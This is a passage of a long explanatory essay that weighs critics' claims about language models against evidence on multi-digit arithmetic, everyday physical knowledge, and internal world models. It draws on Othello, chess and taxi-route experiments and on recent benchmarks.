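The networks that learned to multiply also arranged digits geometrically. In the one trained with steps that were gradually removed, the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits formed another, and the two pentagons stacked to make a prism. The network that failed to learn multiplication showed no obvious pattern.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules instead of a single procedure. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looked for a general addition algorithm in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using numbers of up to nine digits, and found that the model had not learned one.

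Critics who doubted that a language model would learn addition the way a child does at school were thus partly right. But the circles and heuristics compute sums the model has never seen, so they are more than memorised answers. A rule that works for three-digit numbers may still not work for thirty-digit ones.

### Current models with written steps

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (October 2026) gave ten language models 220 addition and multiplication problems, 20 at each length. The numbers had 10 to 1,000 digits in the addition problems and 2 to 20 in the multiplication problems. Reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including chain of thought, and the set-up lists no calculator or other tool. The table shows how many exact answers the four best models gave.

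| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | All products (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |

Three years earlier, GPT-4 had gotten two out of five products of three-digit numbers wrong. All four of these models got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers. They are autoregressive transformers that solve problems by writing out steps, a method that Dziri and colleagues said could not resolve the difficulty. These results overturn their claim, but only for models with further training. Nobody has shown a base model doing the same.

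Models have also improved quickly at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that most already made a noticeable number of errors on 20-digit sums. It concluded that current architectures and training were not sufficient for accurate basic addition. That was fair for the models it tested, but by October the best models were making no mistakes on 100-digit sums.

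Most of the remaining errors are on very long sums, and they have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of the 20 sums of 1,000 digits, and Gemini 4 Argon on 8. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes, they gave complete answers with 1 to 637 wrong digits, in the same form as correct answers. Each model attempted only 20 problems at each length, once each, so small differences between the models mean little.

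Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem if each step can read all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. If a network sees only a small part of the working at a time, it may be possible to test it on everything it could see. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a digital sheet. At each step, it looks at three cells and writes down a digit, a carry and what to do next. The model can encounter only 2,446 different views in these procedures, and it handled all of them correctly. This guarantees exact answers at any length, provided that the ordinary software moving it around the sheet also works.

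That software keeps track of the network's place in the calculation but never computes a digit of the answer. A language model writing a chain of thought must keep track of its own place. Long arithmetic therefore requires only a small set of reliable steps and a dependable way to keep track of them. The network had to learn those steps, since before this training it got only 12 of the 2,446 views right.

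### Current models with tools or without steps

*AI-rithmetic* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only model tested whose accuracy did not drop significantly on longer sums. This refutes any claim that a system built on a language model can't do arithmetic, but it doesn't show what the network itself can compute, because the program does the addition.

Models still do worse without tools or written steps than with a chain of thought, as Baherwani and colleagues note. But Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on products of two four-digit numbers, the size at which direct training of small networks fails, whereas GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit products right. The claim that language models can't do multi-digit multiplication without written steps therefore no longer holds at four digits. These results don't show how a model would do on much longer numbers without written steps,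 but there is little support for calling that impossible, since the size that models can manage has grown and a two-layer network can learn four-digit multiplication perfectly with the right training.

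## Everyday physical facts said to be missing from text

The web contains many worked sums, but people seldom write down that a cup stays on its saucer when someone lifts the saucer, because every reader already knows it. Several critics argued that a model trained on text would therefore never learn such facts, and Yann LeCun gave an example that anyone could check.

### The object on the table

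If you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. Yann LeCun used this example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, saying he believed that no text in the world explains it. He concluded that a machine trained only on text, even "your GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this". He also thought it was hopeless to write such facts down by hand, as one project had been trying to do for 30 years.

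The argument assumes that the fact appears in no text and that a model can learn only what some text states. The first claim may have been nearly true before the interview, but the transcript now includes the fact. An example from earlier in the same interview counts against the second. LeCun asked Fridman to fill the gaps in "the blank is chasing the blank in the savannah". The hunter could be a lion or a cheetah, and the prey a zebra, a wildebeest or a gazelle, but the choices are connected because lions attack bigger animals than cheetahs do. A model trained on enough accounts of hunts can learn which animals go together even if none of the accounts compares their sizes. LeCun complained that language models filled each gap independently and so missed the connection. That is a fault of models that fill several gaps at once. An autoregressive model that has already written "cheetah" bases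 its prediction of the prey partly on that word.

A model could learn about the table through the same kind of inference. Suppose a waiter in a story puts a cake on a trolley in the kitchen and wheels the trolley into the dining room. The story continues "The cake was now in the", and the next word is "dining". A model that hasn't learned that the cake moves with the trolley might give "kitchen" and "dining" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. A model that has learned this might give "dining" 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. A model could also get this story right by associating cakes with dining rooms, but that would not help with suitcases on trains or patients on stretchers. The single rule that things move with whatever they rest on improves the predictions in all of these stories. It also helps a little each time it applies, unlike in the parity problem, where a partial solution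 doesn't improve the predictions at all.

Text is still a skewed sample of the world. People write about the vase that fell when someone bumped the table, but not about the many that stayed put. Text also contains little information about some physical details, such as exactly how far a mug slides before it stops. LeCun's argument is more plausible for these details than for the rule he chose.

### The octopus and the bear

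Bender and Koller's octopus argument rules out far more than knowing one fact about tables. Before the bear appears in the story, one islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. The octopus has seen the other islander answer similar messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. The reply satisfies the inventor, but according to Bender and Koller only because she supplies the meaning herself. The octopus couldn't build the catapult, or even pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

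In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a prompt in which a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only some sticks. A survivalist then begins to tell him what he can do. Their paper printed the first five continuations. One told Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store, another to go back to civilisation and take his gun, and a third to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to appear in text with bears and sticks, but didn't know what the prompt meant.

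They expected critics to reply that a model with enough text would do better, and argued that the amount is irrelevant. People always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a learner that finds a rule doesn't need to memorise every case, which is how networks can add numbers they have never seen together. The octopus also has much less information than a language model, because it has read only two people's messages, while the web text used to train language models includes a lot of advice about bears.

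One of Bender and Koller's two claims is about behaviour. They say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". A model can pass or fail a particular test, such as giving sensible advice about a bear, but the general claim is too vague to test because they do not say how sensitive the test must be. After any success, a critic can ask for a harder one.

Bender and Koller's other claim is that such a system does not learn meaning as they define it. Nothing a model writes could refute this, as their discussion of translation shows. Researchers had built translation programs that learned from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. By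 that reasoning, good advice about bears might not require it either. The claim about meaning may be right, but as Bowman observed, it gives no reason to expect a model to fail at tasks in text.

### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's rerun

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published another for GPT-3. For *My Bet* (2022), Alexander ran nine prompts from the first list and six from the second on a newer version of GPT-3. The table gives six of the fifteen.

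| Situation in the prompt | Model that Marcus tested | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2: five trophies | Three trophies |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | GPT-2: a few drops of beer are left | About a third of a litre is left |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | GPT-2: you will get sick of it fast | You will probably die |
| A little grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice | GPT-3: you drink it and die | You take a sip to see how it tastes |
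| A dining table wider than the doorway | GPT-3: cut the door in half with a table saw | Take the legs off the table |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes" | They are at the dry cleaner's |

Alexander judged that the newer model got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. In one doubtful case, the model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but Americans rarely tell each other they speak English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable prediction of what someone would write. When Alexander asked instead for the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered "English".

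Marcus had mostly reported failures. He concluded that GPT-2's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Later successes do not show that this advice about research was wrong when he gave it. He went further in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw "zero qualitative change". He wrote that language models on their own are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world". He also offered to bet that, with free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical and causal reasoning within a day. He was likely to win, since a model can improve a great deal and still make plenty of mistakes.

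A stronger objection was that Alexander had retested only the prompts that earlier models got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model had started to get wrong. Because the models' output is partly random, retesting only failures can also make a model look improved when it hasn't changed. If it answers every prompt correctly half the time, rerunning its failures will appear to fix half of them. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran their whole set. GPT-3 had passed 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020, and the newer version passed 40 of 80 (50%). The newer version also failed some tests that the older one had passed. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, the older version had answered seven and the newer one answered five.

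Davis and Marcus marked strictly. In one prompt, a diner has a bowl of soup and no spoon. The model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but added that a fork or a straw would do if there were none. They counted the answer as a failure because of the fork. They also found that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes. So GPT-3 did improve between the two versions, but much less than Alexander's six prompts suggested. His comparison with GPT-2 is more convincing because the difference between the models is much larger.

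There doesn't seem to be a published test of LeCun's pushed-table example on a model trained only on text. In the nearest case from Davis and Marcus's set, a sack of potatoes is on top of a bag of flour, and GPT-3 correctly said that you need to lift the sack off to get at the flour. So a model trained only on text could use the fact that one object was resting on another, although this prompt didn't require it to know that the two would move together. A clean test of the table example would now be difficult, because LeCun's remark put both the question and the answer on the web.

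Marcus's prompts have the same problem. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of his problems that GPT-3 had failed. One reader suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on those examples. Another replied in the post's comments that they had reworded a couple and GPT-4 had done just as well. Marcus objected at the time that nobody outside OpenAI could explain GPT-4's successes without knowing what was in its training data. OpenAI had also designed GPT-4 to accept images, so its results are not clean evidence about learning from text alone.

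For some time, models still often got simple physical questions wrong. Freethink described one from the period of GPT-4o, another model that accepts images. Someone puts a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down to look at its underside, and turns it back. The question is how many vegetables are still on the plate, and the correct answer is none.

### Current models and what images change

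*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and four of these families deal with everyday physics, such as gravity and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. They also gave at least one right answer in every family, including the four on physics.

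Their scores were lower when a family counted only if a model kept getting it right across repeated tries and all the variants. The top five averaged 85.8%, the best scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues had kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores understate how often models get everyday questions right. Leading models still make elementary mistakes, as Marcus predicted, but a model that is right 97% of the time on questions chosen for their difficulty is a poor example of inherent weakness.

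About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a photograph without steam rising from them. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions in text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) found a far larger gap between models and people on 522 questions about what photographs and videos imply. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. On questions about physical and spatial relations, the scores were 53.6% and 94.9%. Shown a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models answered that the chains were slack, but they were taut. The scores are rising quickly, though. Claude Opus 5 got 30.5% of the questions right, and its successor Opus 5.5 got 44.6%.

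Training on images takes a model outside the scope of the original claims. LeCun's GPT 5000 learned only from text, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning if its training connected text to something else. They gave the example of a model trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to link the two, which could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Captions supply that link, so a current model trained on them doesn't refute Bender and Koller by counting the dogs correctly.

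Models that also learn from images now do worst when they have to get the facts from a picture, which suggests that the lack of physical facts in text was not the only obstacle. Some of these errors may have little to do with physics, since a model can correctly answer in text that a chain under load is taut and still misread a photograph of one. LeCun explains the errors differently, arguing that the models learn from images in the wrong way.

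### LeCun's position in 2026

In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun explained that a language model can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite, but a video can continue in endlessly many ways. In a 2026 interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction, and a system that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on such details. He wants systems that predict an abstract description of the scene instead. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build them, so he has a financial as well as a scientific stake in the argument.

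LeCun told Gamble that language models work well for code and mathematics because much of the reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. For everyday matters that need a little common sense, and certainly for planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there". In April 2026, he said that current systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

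He still concludes, as he did in 2022, that training on text will not lead to human-level intelligence, but his argument has changed. He used to say that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in fifty times as many bytes as a language model's training text contained. In the interview with Gamble he put both at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, because the estimate for the eyes had come down and the training texts had grown. The comparison therefore now shows only that a child learns from a different kind of information, not that text contains too little. His earlier example, the table, was a single fact that a chatbot could get right or wrong in a sentence. He now claims that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

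The claim about the table technically still stands, because there is no recorded answer from a model trained only on text. The reason LeCun gave for it now looks weaker, since such models plainly learn some physical facts that people rarely spell out. The newer claim is false if taken literally. Even GPT-3 could predict that a table would fit through a doorway once someone took its legs off. If LeCun means predictions reliable enough to run a factory or a household robot, questions in text can't settle the matter. He pointed out in the debate with Brown that there were still no robots that could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. A language model that reliably controlled such a robot in unfamiliar kitchens would be a counterexample.

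## Board games as a test of internal world models

It is easier to check whether a model has an internal picture of a board game than of a kitchen or factory, because nobody can list everything a picture of a kitchen or factory should contain. The whole world of a board game is the position on the board, and a short program can work out the correct position after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore train a model only on lists of moves and then look inside it for a representation of the board.

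Whether researchers find a "world model" depends on how they define one. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define it modestly as "an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the latent state" of whatever generates the data. In the weak sense used here, a model has a world model if its predictions depend on such a representation. The strong sense also requires coherence. The model's predictions must follow the rules in every situation, including ones unlike its training data, and it should be able to use the same representation when it learns a new task about the same world.

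### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which may have changed several times. A list of moves records only the squares where the players put their discs, not the colours of the discs after each move.

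Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer only to predict the next move in such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill, and they gave it no information about the rules or how the squares were arranged. They trained one version on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random, and another on about 112,000 championship games between people. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

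To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million random games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet only 0.02% of the new network's top predictions were illegal. Some of the excluded games reach positions that also arise from other openings, but the network's input is only the moves, and its training data contained none of those sequences.

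Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board. A nonlinear probe could in principle work out the position itself from a record of the moves, so they also trained nonlinear probes on an untrained network. These got about 26% of the squares wrong, so the lower error rate must come mostly from what the network learned in training.

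A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example with one disc black instead of white. They had to repeat the change at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers partly reversed it using information from earlier ones. They then compared the network's most probable next moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the change and 2.68 without it.

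The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the hardest to explain by surface statistics, because a list of correlations between moves has no entries for these boards. A network that works out legal moves from the contents of the squares can still handle them.

### How the network represents the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6% right at the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes trained to classify them by colour. The network therefore stored the board more simply than the failure of the earlier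 linear probes had suggested.

The difference arises because the players alternate, so a disc that keeps its colour is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover the colour, a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, because a disc is black if it is "mine" or it is White's turn, but not both. A weighted sum cannot compute this, as with the two bits in Malach's example. The network does not need colours, because the rules are the same for both players.

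Linear representations are also easier to edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The network's predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier method produced about as few errors.

The network seems to combine several methods to predict legal moves, and not all of them depend on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions.

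OthelloGPT also uses many narrow rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a short decision tree to each neuron to predict from the board and the latest move when it would be active. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Some neurons, for example, respond when a particular diagonal makes a square legal to play.

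To test these descriptions, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons associated with one such pattern. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the right moves, but the small size of the effect shows that other parts of the network contribute too. These pattern-specific neurons resemble the "bag of heuristics" that researchers found in arithmetic. But earlier work that Singh and colleagues describe indicates that in Othello the first layers mostly work out the board and later ones apply rules to it, so a network can have both heuristics and a world model in the weak sense.

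### Other networks and chess

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of their answers contained an illegal move. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch, at least with smaller sets of games.

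Yuan and Søgaard also rotated the activations of one model to match those of another and found similarities of up to 97.2%. They describe this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, since the models appear to have learned the layout of the board without seeing one. The legal-move results are good evidence that the Othello finding does not depend on one model design. The similarity scores are weaker evidence, because they show only that two models have organised the same lists of moves in similar ways, not that either has linked the moves to anything outside the lists. The compared models had also learned from only 20,000 games, and about 27% to 38% of their top predictions on random games were still illegal.

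Chess has more complicated rules, with six kinds of piece that move differently. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained language models on chess games and argued, partly from probes, that they too had developed a model of the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, summarise this work and use some of the same games, but are more pessimistic about how reliable such models are.

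### Same place, different route

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and continues until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. A model that is nearly always right may therefore have recovered almost none of the rules, although one that predicted the legal next moves exactly after every possible sequence would have recovered them completely.

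Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead than one move. Their compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. On a regular street grid, a taxi that goes north and then east reaches the same corner as one that goes east and then north, so the same routes should be possible from there. The distinction test checks whether, after sequences that lead to different states, the model recognises the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

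They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Almost all of the models' predicted turns were legal, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

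The table shows how the three taxi models and Li and colleagues' two Othello models scored on the tests. A perfect score is 1.00. The last column gives the share of complete routes or games that remained legal when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the model's choices with random legal ones.

| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Legal with 10% detours |
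|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each taxi model's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding new ones only when a route required it. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, it looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were more than occasional errors by a system with the right map.

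The compression test is strict, because a pair of sequences fails if the model accepts even one of 30 sampled continuations after one sequence but not after the other. The tests are also somewhat unfair to the models trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of such routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so its output would look as if it had never learned that the turn exists. The detour results are harder to dismiss, because detours led the models to propose impossible turns.

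### Random and championship games

The same problem affects championship Othello. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so a model can minimise the loss only by working out exactly which moves are legal. Championship players avoid bad moves, so a model that predicts their play well will give a terrible legal move almost the same probability as an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about models trained on high-quality chess games. Random games also include many strange positions that good players would never reach, so a model trained on them gets practice recovering from odd moves.

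The number of games probably matters as well, since the random set was about 180 times as large as the championship set. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2 from scratch on 200,000 random games, more than the championship set contains, and its top prediction was still illegal 13.6% of the time. A model trained on the same number of random games as championship games might therefore have failed the coherence tests too.

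Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models by combining six sets of games, which differed in the kind and number of games, with four training methods. Some methods added objectives such as predicting the board, but even the models trained only on next-token prediction did well on ordinary games. Across all four methods, models trained on the largest sets predicted a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

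They then had other programs play against the models and try to provoke an illegal move. The most effective opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 97% of games. All 24 models could be led into illegal moves, and against most of them at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

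Next-token models trained on large sets of games between people or chess programs seemed more robust at first, but the one trained on 16 million human games did much worse when games began with random moves. The strongest opponent succeeded against it in about 39% of games that began with an opening from the training set and 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. For an opponent that moved at random, the figures were 11% and 50%. Training on human games had therefore kept the model in familiar positions, where it rarely went wrong, rather than making it better at applying the rules everywhere.

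Balogh and Jelasity also found that the models' predictions often seemed to depend little on the board. One of their opponents tried to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Two next-token models, one trained on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games, made illegal moves against this opponent. More than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe reported, so the models usually had the information they needed to avoid the mistake but did not use it.

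The chess results may not contradict the Othello experiments, in which changing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions. Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes on the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues edited the representation from the middle of the network onwards. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to choose a move. The chess results show that a network can choose an illegal move even when a probe can read the board, but not that the middle layers ignore the board.

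### Using the board for a new task

A person who knows how to play Othello could quickly learn to say which player has more discs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether training on Othello games gives networks a similar advantage. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and compared its answers for other games. If the network was using the board, it should give the same answer for two games that had reached the same position, and often different answers for two that had not.

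Almost all the networks' Othello moves were already legal, though Vafa and colleagues give the figure as nearly 100% in one passage and about 90% in another. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen Othello before this further training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures learning to play had not helped.

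The score for telling boards apart may be too harsh. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels, and a network that represents the board square by square would naturally give them similar answers. The other score is more worrying, since a network that relied only on the board would treat two routes to the same position the same way. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the board and found that many of the wrong boards had exactly the right set of legal moves, so the networks had recovered only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

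A similar experiment with planets had an even clearer result. A transformer learned to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. They looked for a formula that fit its answers and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's law. As they note, Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns long before Newton explained them. The network could therefore predict orbits accurately without having learned about forces.

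### Why some squares matter less

If training mainly rewards predicting the next move, a network should represent a square less well when the square's contents do not affect which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues confirmed this in an Othello model trained on random games. Their linear probes identified the contents of relevant squares more accurately than those of irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

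A square that is irrelevant to the next move can matter a few moves later, which is why the network learns about it at all. Rofin and colleagues separated the training signal into the same parts as in their experiments on Conditioned Majority. The signal from the next move improved the representation of relevant squares but had no clear effect on irrelevant ones. The representation of irrelevant squares improved only through later predictions that used them and through weights the network had learned for other positions in the sequence.

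This explains much of the fragility that Vafa and colleagues found. Two boards with the same legal moves may differ only in squares that don't yet affect which moves are legal, and the network represents those squares least accurately.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of games of ordinary Othello and one of several variants. One variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens that name the squares. The network represented both games in almost the same way, apart from a rotation. After correcting for the rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random representations. What the network had learned therefore did not depend on particular tokens.

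In another variant, players remove trapped discs instead of changing their colour, and the rules for legal moves are looser. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Such lists are rare, because most games of the variant soon include a move that would be illegal in Othello. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 in 20 million games of the variant would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. When they gave the network longer lists that were legal in both games, probes could read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. In a milder variant, where lists that fit both games were common, the network kept track of both boards.

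Training data can also make a world model the easiest way to predict well. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies random walks on a square grid that must end at a given point after a fixed number of steps. If a walker has to be back at its starting point after 20 steps, and after six steps it is three squares to the right and one square up, its next step will be left with a probability of 37%, down with 28%, up with 20% and right with 15%. These probabilities depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left.

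Small transformers learned to make these predictions as accurately as possible. Their activations first represented the walker's position and the time, and later layers turned these into probabilities for the next step. The first stage was nearly identical for different endpoints and obstacles. It also takes a transformer little computation, because attention is good at taking averages, and the average of the steps so far is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, predicted just as well without a separate stage like this. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require every network to represent the world in the same way.

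### Verdicts on the claim

The weak version of the claim that next-token prediction yields only surface statistics is wrong. The Othello network was trained only on next-token prediction, yet it represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The mine/yours probes and the edits that produced impossible boards make it very unlikely that this finding is an artefact of the probes.

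The board-game results show that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent a hidden state if the data contain enough information to determine it. A list of Othello moves determines the position completely. LeCun doubted that a system could build a model of the physical world by predicting words because he thought text contains too little information, and the results do not refute that.

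In the strong sense, the result depends on how much coherence the claim requires. If the claim is that a next-token predictor can never follow the rules reliably outside familiar situations, the Othello model trained on random games is strong evidence against it. It scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the tests in the table, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal even when Vafa and colleagues replaced up to half of its moves, sometimes with the legal moves to which it had given the lowest probability.

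The claim still stands if it means that no such model will be flawless and able to use its knowledge freely in new tasks. The Othello model occasionally predicts illegal moves, an opponent can cause errors in every chess model that Balogh and Jelasity trained, and training on Othello did not help networks learn other tasks about the board. But these are failures of particular small models, and the chess models became harder to force into errors with more training games.

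Balogh and Jelasity also cite a formal limit that is not specific to next-token prediction. A 1967 result by Gold implies that no method can always learn from examples alone exactly which sequences a set of rules allows. They also cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, under reasonable assumptions, a system can learn to produce only valid sequences if it does not have to be able to produce all of them. A model that never makes an illegal move is therefore possible in principle, even if it never learns that some unusual moves are legal.

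### Models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have found simple world models of the weak kind in language models too. Abdou and colleagues found that the activations of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, partly reflect how colours are related in a standard colour space. Gurnee and Tegmark later found that larger models represent places and dates along consistent directions in their activations. In such studies, researchers can look only for facts they already know how to describe, and the mine/yours result shows that a probe can easily miss a representation if it is trained to detect the wrong form.

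The tests of coherence are harder to apply to text, because nobody has a complete set of rules for the world it describes. But text is more like championship games than random ones. People mostly write about things that happen and plans that make sense, so a model is trained on few examples of situations that are possible but that nobody would bring about. It may have a good grasp of ordinary situations and still make surprising mistakes in strange ones. However, web text is far larger and more varied than any set of championship games, and in chess more data reliably made the models more robust.

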